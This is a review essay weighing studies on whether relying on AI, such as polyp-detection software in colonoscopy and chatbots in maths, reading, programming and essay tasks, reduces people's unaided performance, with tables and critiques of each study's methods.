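Hospitals routinely record what their doctors find, so researchers can compare doctors' unaided work before and after hospitals introduced AI. Studies of airline pilots rarely include earlier results for the same people. The comparisons of doctors have mostly covered colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube carrying a camera to the far end of the bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the bowel wall on a screen. The aim is to find and remove small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the type that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Folds in the bowel hide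 some of these, and doctors fail to recognise others that appear on the screen.

Detection software analyses the camera image in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still has to steer the tube, bring the whole wall into view and judge whether each box marks a real polyp. Doctors who use the software therefore keep practising the physical side of the work. If they lose any skill, it should be the ability to search the image and notice polyps without a prompt.

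The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend at least 25%. A laboratory has to confirm that a polyp is an adenoma, so Norway's national register uses a simpler measure, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The doctor estimates a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument. Neither measure shows how many polyps the doctor missed, because nobody knows how many the patient had. A lower rate can mean that doctors searched less well or that their patients had fewer polyps.

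### Lower detection in Poland

The best-known evidence of a loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so withdrawal was intermittent. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

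The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
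| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Researchers often express such a change as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of examinations that found an adenoma divided by the number that did not:

odds ratio = (145 ÷ 503) ÷ (226 ÷ 569) ≈ 0.73

Budzyń and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89) after adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

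Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before the software arrived and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but any loss was probably mainly of smaller or less advanced adenomas.

### Did the software cause the fall?

The trial randomly assigned examinations after December 2021 to be done with or without the software, so doctors could not choose easier or harder patients for the unaided ones. But every earlier examination was unaided, so the comparison between the two periods is not randomised, and any difference in detection could be due to something else that changed that winter.

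The mix of patients changed. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection, since men in the study had more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered detection, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so a change in age within either group could still have affected the result. They also did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination.

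A bigger change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The four centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the analysis rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers did not record.

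Detection rates with the software on give some support to these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. A similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. Many studies of everyday practice find no benefit from such software, so 34% may be too optimistic. Even so, the rate was no higher than before the software was introduced. Tiredness or healthier patients would lower detection whether the software was on or off, but so would doctors becoming less careful in general.

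Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that, if using the software made doctors worse without it, trials comparing aided with unaided examinations by the same doctors would exaggerate its benefit. In the months after the software was introduced, it appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded beforehand. The argument depends on the fall in unaided detection being real, and the apparent gain from the software is also uncertain. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for that gain runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 7.5.

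The fall was also very uneven. The published totals make it possible to work out the change at each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, software off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 points |

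Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it should not lower the average across all four unless the group's overall rate was unusually high by chance in the first three months.

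The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's change could easily be chance. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the shortfall in detections. There is no obvious reason why the software would affect female doctors more. The female group may simply include a few doctors who had high rates at the start. Individual rates are also very uncertain, because each doctor performed an average of 34 later unaided examinations.

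### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the software caused the fall, skill decay is an unlikely explanation. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The doctors also kept practising, doing almost half of their examinations in the later period unaided. In the research on unused skills, people lost accuracy slowly even when they stopped practising altogether.

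Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. If so, doctors were making less effort, and their effort could recover quickly if they knew the software was gone for good.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning the image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be sensible while the software is on but harmful when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and nobody measured how well they exposed it, so the study does not show whether doctors reallocated their effort or became careless. Replying to this letter and other critics,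 Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven doctors were inexperienced, having previously performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

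| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after v before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| All (13) | 520 of 1,753 (29.7%) | 548 of 1,739 (31.5%) | 457 of 1,521 (30.0%) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

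The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for patient characteristics. It made no clear difference to the experienced doctors. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates than before and three had higher rates.

"No significant change" still leaves room for a real loss. The lower end of each interval shows how large that loss could plausibly be. For the experienced doctors, the odds before AI were 304 ÷ 771, or 0.394:

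lowest plausible odds after removal = 0.394 × 0.76 ≈ 0.300

lowest plausible rate = 0.300 ÷ 1.300 ≈ 23.1%

That would be a fall of about 5 points from 28.3%. The same calculation gives a possible fall of about 5 points for the inexperienced doctors and 4 for all 13. The study therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 6 points unlikely, but it cannot rule out one of 3 or 4 points, which would still matter to patients.

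The inexperienced doctors' rate was 4.4 points higher after removal than before, mostly because doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the examinations. Two doctors with above-average rates performed 244 of the 476 final examinations, while three with below-average rates performed only 56. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 is adjusted for these differences between doctors, which is why it is so close to 1.

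However, the before-and-after ratios do not adjust for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues included a factor in their adjusted analysis only if it first showed some sign of an effect on its own, and the change from before AI to after its removal did not. The inexperienced doctors' patients had a median age of 56 before AI and 61 after its removal, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Both changes should make polyps easier to find, so they could have hidden a small loss in detection.

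Learning could also have hidden a decline. The inexperienced doctors performed their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first ones, and might have been expected to improve in that time. The study had no group that never used the software, so it cannot show whether these doctors improved less than they would have without it. This is less of a concern for the experienced doctors, who had less left to learn.

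### Why the two studies differ

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced Norwegian doctors, so both are compatible with a modest loss. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance alone could plausibly explain it.

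If the difference is real, the main reason may be that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs during a period of AI use and disappears some time after the software is withdrawn. This is plausible because only the Norwegian doctors had to work without the software permanently.

If skills had decayed from lack of practice, detection should have fallen more among the Norwegian doctors, who used the software in every examination of the middle phase, than among the Polish doctors, who worked without it on many days. It fell more among the Polish doctors, which fits reduced effort or altered habits better, provided that their decline was not due to changes in patients or workload.

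But neither study measured a loss and then a recovery in the same doctors.

| Unaided examinations | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Yes | Yes |
| During the period of AI use | Yes | No |
| After complete removal | No | Yes |

The Norwegian doctors may not have lost any skill while using the software. The experienced ones gained no measurable benefit from it, and Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who get little from a tool may not come to rely on it. A brief loss could also be missing from the averages, because the experienced doctors' final examinations took place on average about four months after their examinations with AI, and the researchers did not report the first weeks after removal separately.

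The Norwegian measure could also miss much of a loss in detection, because it counts only polyps of 5 millimetres or more. Detection software helps mainly with small, subtle polyps, and doctors who stopped looking carefully for those might find fewer adenomas overall but just as many larger polyps. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland is consistent with this.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

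A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is harder to reconcile with the idea that doctors do worse while they use the software intermittently. One hospital had the software in half of its examination rooms from January 2021 to December 2023, and, as in Poland, the doctors worked both with and without it over the same months. The researchers matched patients in the two sets of rooms by age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness, which left 4,712 colonoscopies. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed them.

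The researchers tracked unaided performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when a doctor finds an adenoma and the other way when the doctor does not, so a lasting decline appears as a steady drift in the wrong direction. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before they had the software improved at unaided detection, while those who had been below 25% showed no significant change. A conference abstract by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, reports overall detection rates of 40.5% with the software and 32.4% without it.

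This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, and it covers three years instead of three months. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. There was no group that never used the software, so a loss could have cancelled out part of the improvement. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the findings but points out that they come from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were highly experienced.)

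The matching may also have left important differences between the patients. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software's boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers report 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. They think unmeasured differences between patients are more likely to explain the gap, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and doctors would rarely need help to see them. If they are right, patients in the rooms without the software may have had more disease to find, and unaided performance may look better than it was.

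### Where doctors look

Doctors could detect less disease because they search the screen differently, even if they have lost no knowledge. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 doctors and nurses, about half of them novices. Each person watched the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked, successfully in 17 cases.

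| Median result | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to react to a polyp | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Videos in which people mistook normal tissue for a polyp | 4 | 6 |
| Distance the eyes travelled, all videos | 249 cm | 233 cm |
| Distance the eyes travelled, videos without polyps | 369 cm | 330 cm |

With the boxes, people moved their eyes about 6% less overall and 11% less in the videos without polyps, where they were only searching. Troya and colleagues suspect they were waiting for a box to appear. This resembles the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris proposed for people who watched an expert system make decisions.

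The habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted once the boxes were gone, which the experiment does not show. The experiment tracked people's eyes as they watched with and without boxes, but it did not compare how they watched without boxes before and after a long period of using them. People also found just as many polyps when their eyes moved less, and they could not steer the camera as they would in a real examination.

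Moving the eyes less is not necessarily a bad sign, either. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, an analysis of data from a randomised trial, linked slow eye movements to finding more adenomas, probably because doctors miss small growths when their gaze jumps over them. Where doctors look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports a trial of a system that tracked doctors' eyes and guided their gaze towards the edges of the screen. The system raised detection from 39.2% to 53.3%, with little change in the time doctors took. Changes in gaze can therefore affect detection by more than the fall seen in Poland. Researchers could test the explanation directly by recording doctors' gaze on unaided days before and after they start using detection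 software.

### Doctors who trained with AI

All these doctors had learned to find polyps before they used the software. Doctors who train with it might never learn to search for themselves. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who trained with detection software and three who trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed after training.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had trained without it. They found flat growths called sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although data on this were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more thoroughly from frequent alerts during training.

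The figures cover 6,000 patients but only six doctors, three in each group, so they are less certain than they look. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference. The result is still evidence against the fear that training with the software inevitably leaves doctors unable to work without it.

### Radiology and pathology

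There is much less evidence from other branches of medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for research on AI and doctors' diagnostic performance, and found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. The review includes no such study from radiology (interpreting scans) or pathology (examining tissue). The search was not exhaustive, since one person chose the studies and the review omits the Norwegian trial, published two months before the search ended.

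Radiology does have experiments on software that is on but fails to help. Sánchez describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the software and 71% without it. The readers had not lost skill, since they could still find most of these cancers on their own. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that there was nothing to find.

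Expecting help may be enough to lower detection. Budzyń and colleagues cite another mammography experiment in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. If the same is true of colonoscopy, a doctor's performance without the software may depend partly on whether they expect a colleague or a later examination to catch what they miss. Large trials have not yet tested such effects. The largest in Sánchez's review, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reported the cancers found at screening and between screenings, as well as the radiologists' workload, but not how well the same radiologists later read scans without AI.

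## How does using a chatbot affect later work without it?

People who use chatbots are often still learning the work, unlike most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies. If they do badly without the chatbot, they may never have had the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing capabilities from forming new ones. It argues that records of AI use in ordinary work reveal far more about how people use the skills they have than about whether they are gaining any.

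Researchers have to test people without the chatbot to find out whether they are learning. In experiments on arithmetic, reading, school mathematics and programming, people who had used the chatbot did worse on these tests than those who had never had it. They did better in an experiment on learning a new topic and writing an essay about it.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, while the control group did all 15 without help. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. After about ten minutes it disappeared without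 warning, and people did the last three problems alone. The instructions had told them it would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.

Liu and colleagues recorded how many of the last three problems people solved and how many they skipped. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on scores. Since wrong guesses carried no penalty, the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

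The second experiment repeated the first with improvements. The third tested reading comprehension, with five practice questions and three final ones. For each question, participants read two short texts on the same subject and had to work out how the writer of one would respond to the other.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
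|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10%* | 7%* |
| Third, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

*Difference not statistically significant.

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying. As a result, the control group lost 43 of 163 members and the AI group only six of 191, including people who failed an attention check. More weak solvers therefore probably remained in the AI group.

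The control group's higher dropout rate could account for the whole 17-point gap. If the control group had lost members at the same rate as the AI group, about 38 more would have stayed. If those 38 had solved none of the final problems, the control group's average would have been about 56%, no better than the AI group's. This is the worst case, and some of them would probably have solved at least one problem, but the first experiment is still weak evidence by itself.

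In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared. Liu and colleagues excluded only people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, which removed 41 from each group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions that everyone had already seen. It disappeared before the final problems, just as the AI did, so a sudden change of screen can't explain the result.

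With these repairs, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six, or from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36). It was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems, at 78% against 85%. But the difference in skipping could easily be chance, so the evidence that people gave up more often comes mainly from the reading experiment. That experiment screened people with a single question, which is a crude way to match two groups of about 85. When Liu and colleagues dropped the AI group's two lowest scorers as a check, the group's disadvantage in questions solved fell only from 13 points to 11.

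### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The scores below for the opening problems are calculated from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.

| Use of the AI | People | Opening problems solved | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
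| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it (control group) | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The harm appears only among people who asked for answers. Because people chose how to use the AI, this doesn't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. Those who wanted to finish quickly would be more likely to ask for answers and to skip problems later, even if using the AI had no effect on them.

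The 37 people who ignored the AI show how much such differences can matter. They practised alone, as the control group did, but solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Since they did not use the AI, this 12-point gap must come from the sort of people they were or from chance. It is as large as the gap between the control group and those who asked for answers.

The groups started with similar scores, which Liu and colleagues take to mean they had similar skill and motivation. But those scores came from three one-step problems, which are a poor guide to who will persist with a harder one. People also didn't describe how they had used the AI until after the final problems, so a bad result could have affected their memory of it.

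### Missed practice or less effort?

Someone who copied 11 answers had solved 11 fewer fraction problems than someone in the control group. That person may also have been less willing to try. Liu and colleagues emphasise this second explanation, suggesting that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel more laborious, and that people who never struggle with a problem do not find out what they can do.

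Skipped problems counted as wrong, so more skipping lowers the share of problems solved. Leaving them out shows roughly how much skipping affects that share.

| Experiment | Correct answers per problem attempted, after AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 71% | 83% |
| Second, fractions | 79% | 83% |
| Third, reading | 83% | 90% |

People who had used the AI still made more mistakes on the problems they attempted, so skipping problems doesn't fully explain their worse performance. This doesn't show whether they lacked practice or effort, because careless guesses and honest mistakes look the same in the data.

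One detail of the fractions experiments supports missed practice as an explanation. The first of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among the practice problems. People in the control group had either worked it out a few minutes earlier or got it wrong and seen the correct solution. Someone who copied the AI's answer might have done neither.

The design has only two groups, and they differ in both practice and exposure to AI. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated, such as watching a film, could help separate the explanations. If this group did as badly as the AI group, missed practice would be enough to explain the result. If it did better, using the AI must have done some further harm. Paying people for correct answers on the final problems would also help, because if the gap then disappeared, it would have come from a difference in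 effort.

Low effort would have been reasonable under these conditions. Pay was fixed, and people who knew that the AI would be missing for "some problems" could have expected it to return, so the withdrawal may have seemed intermittent to them.

Missed practice and low effort are both different from losing an established skill, which ten minutes of help could hardly cause. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect could have worn off within the hour. They list the immediate testing and the brief exposure to AI among their study's limitations.

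### School mathematics

Schoolchildren have more to lose from missed practice because they are still learning the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in a journal in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details of the method.

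Each class had four 90-minute sessions over a term, covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or devices. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, while others also had one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like the ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

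| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The fall in exam scores was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. The 95% interval for its effect on exam scores runs from roughly three points worse to two points better, so it prevented most of the harm without producing a clear benefit.

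GPT Base was also often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, it was correct only 51% of the time. They found no clear sign that pupils had learned wrong methods from the chatbot. If pupils had, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning.

Pupils probably copied the chatbot's answers without reading its solutions closely. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch for pupils who read the solutions. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer.

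The school experiment avoids the main weakness of the fractions experiment's comparison between answers and hints, because pupils did not choose their chatbot. It still doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. Laptops can't explain the harm, because pupils with GPT Tutor used them too.

Low effort is also a weaker explanation here than in the fractions experiments, because the exam counted towards pupils' final grades and they had known all along that they would sit it without the chatbot. But the exam came straight after practice, and Bastani and colleagues do not report whether the pupils were still behind weeks later.

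### Programmers learning something new

Professionals also have to learn on the job. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, and all could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

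The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The programmers had no skill in Trio to lose, so the lower score means that the AI group learned less from the work they finished.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

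The largest gap in the quiz was in debugging, which means finding and diagnosing faults in code. Overseers need the same skill to check AI-written code. A programmer who learns a library by letting an AI write the code may be unable to tell when the AI has used it wrongly. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and each group had 26 people, so the comparison needs repeating.

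A plausible reason for the gap is that programmers without AI got more practice in debugging. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a result.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

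| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
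| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The pattern resembles the split between answers and hints, and it has the same weakness because people chose their own approach. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people who may just have been good programmers. Even so, the slowest group learned the least, so spending longer on a task with an AI does not guarantee learning. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

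Participants received a flat fee and did not need to know Trio for their jobs. Programmers who needed the library for work might have read the code more carefully. But newer coding agents can do a whole task from a single instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, since a chat assistant at least makes people think about what to ask.

Shen and Tamkin's early trials also raise a doubt about online experiments in general. On one recruitment platform, 25% to 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked participants not to use other AI tools. If some used them anyway during the final problems, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one, depending on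 which group cheated more.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) reported a benefit in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists. They brought 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States into supervised computer rooms and gave each an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing). The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write a roughly 500-word essay. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two thirds of those did. All the students then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for a longer test with new questions and wrote a second essay, again without help.

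| Unaided test | AI not allowed | Gain from AI access (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, 5 questions | 56.3% | +6.7 points (0.4 to 13.0) |
| One week later, 10 questions | 49.5% | +5.1 points (0.6 to 9.6) |

Each gain is about 0.27 standard deviations. The gain after a week is half a question out of ten, and given the intervals, the true gains could be very small. But both results are in the opposite direction from those of the other experiments, and the one after a week is the only one measured after a delay.

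Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. About 17% of students with AI access broke the rules during the first test, compared with 5% of the others. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of the gain.

The second essays give weaker support. Students who had been allowed AI a week earlier scored significantly higher on two of the five graded qualities, writing style and relevance to the question. Neither difference would remain significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing five qualities at once. The overall quality of their essays was 0.20 standard deviations higher, which could be due to chance.

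The gains seem to come mainly from how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI access spent a smaller share of that time writing (down 5.3 percentage points from 53.4%) and a larger share reading and searching (up 4.4 points from 44.5%). The test asked about the topic, so students who let the AI do some of the drafting had more time to read about what they would be tested on.

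Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort students by their chat records. About half of those who used AI had worked with it, for example by asking it to explain concepts, and about a third had it do the work for them.

| Gain over students without AI (standard deviations) | Worked with the AI | Had the AI do the work |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, written with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Second essay, unaided | 0.22 | 0.02 |
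| Immediate test, unaided | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test one week later, unaided | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Students who had the AI do the work had a large advantage on the first essay but none on the second, which suggests that the advantage came from the AI's writing. Unlike the people who asked for answers to fraction problems, they did no worse than the control group on any measure. The students again chose how to use the AI, and the groups were small, with perhaps 35 students in one and 23 in the other, so the difference between 0.29 and 0.19 means little.

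### Why the results differ

| Task | Prior skill | Reason to do well on the test | Time until test | Effect of AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, second experiment | Most knew the basics | None beyond a request to try | None | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | Most could do it | None beyond a request to try | None | −0.42 |
| School mathematics, GPT Base | Still learning | Final grades | Same session | −0.19 |
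| New programming library | None | None (flat fee) | None | −0.74 |
| New topic and essay, test of knowledge | Very little | Tickets in a cash lottery | None | +0.27 |
| New topic and essay, test of knowledge | Very little | Tickets in a cash lottery | One week | +0.27 |

The essay students were already ahead on the first day, so the delay before testing can't explain the opposite results. None of the harmful effects in the table comes from a delayed test, which limits what we can conclude about lasting harm. Results from other research are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite two experiments that found gains after a day or a week, while Liu and colleagues cite one by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with AI showed lasting deficits.

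Incentives probably matter, but they aren't enough to prevent harm. Unlike the essay students, the people solving fractions could not win money for correct answers, which fits the idea that low effort caused some of the harm in the fractions group. The Turkish pupils had their grades at stake and still did worse.

Prior skill is also a poor general explanation, because the programmers and the essay students were both new to the material but had opposite results. Within the essay experiment, students in the bottom quarter by grades gained almost nothing from AI, and the others gained more. This may mean that people need some knowledge or good study habits to benefit.

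Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, found hints of the same thing among competitive programmers. Yao searched practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving problems at the first attempt with few quick retries. Programmers who showed more of these signs improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite contests. Yao suggests that qualifying for such contests screens out people who let AI do their practice. But someone who practises on easy problems without AI would also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly.

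The broad type of task may not matter much. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between problem-solving tasks and knowledge-acquisition tasks. It may matter more whether the AI did the part of the work that the test later measured. In the fractions and school experiments, the AI could solve the kind of problem that people then had to solve alone. In the essay experiment, the AI could write the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts, which students still had to read about.

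Contractor and Reyes find a similar pattern across 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and losses often occur when the AI could do the practice for the learner. The average excludes the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, which would have lowered it.

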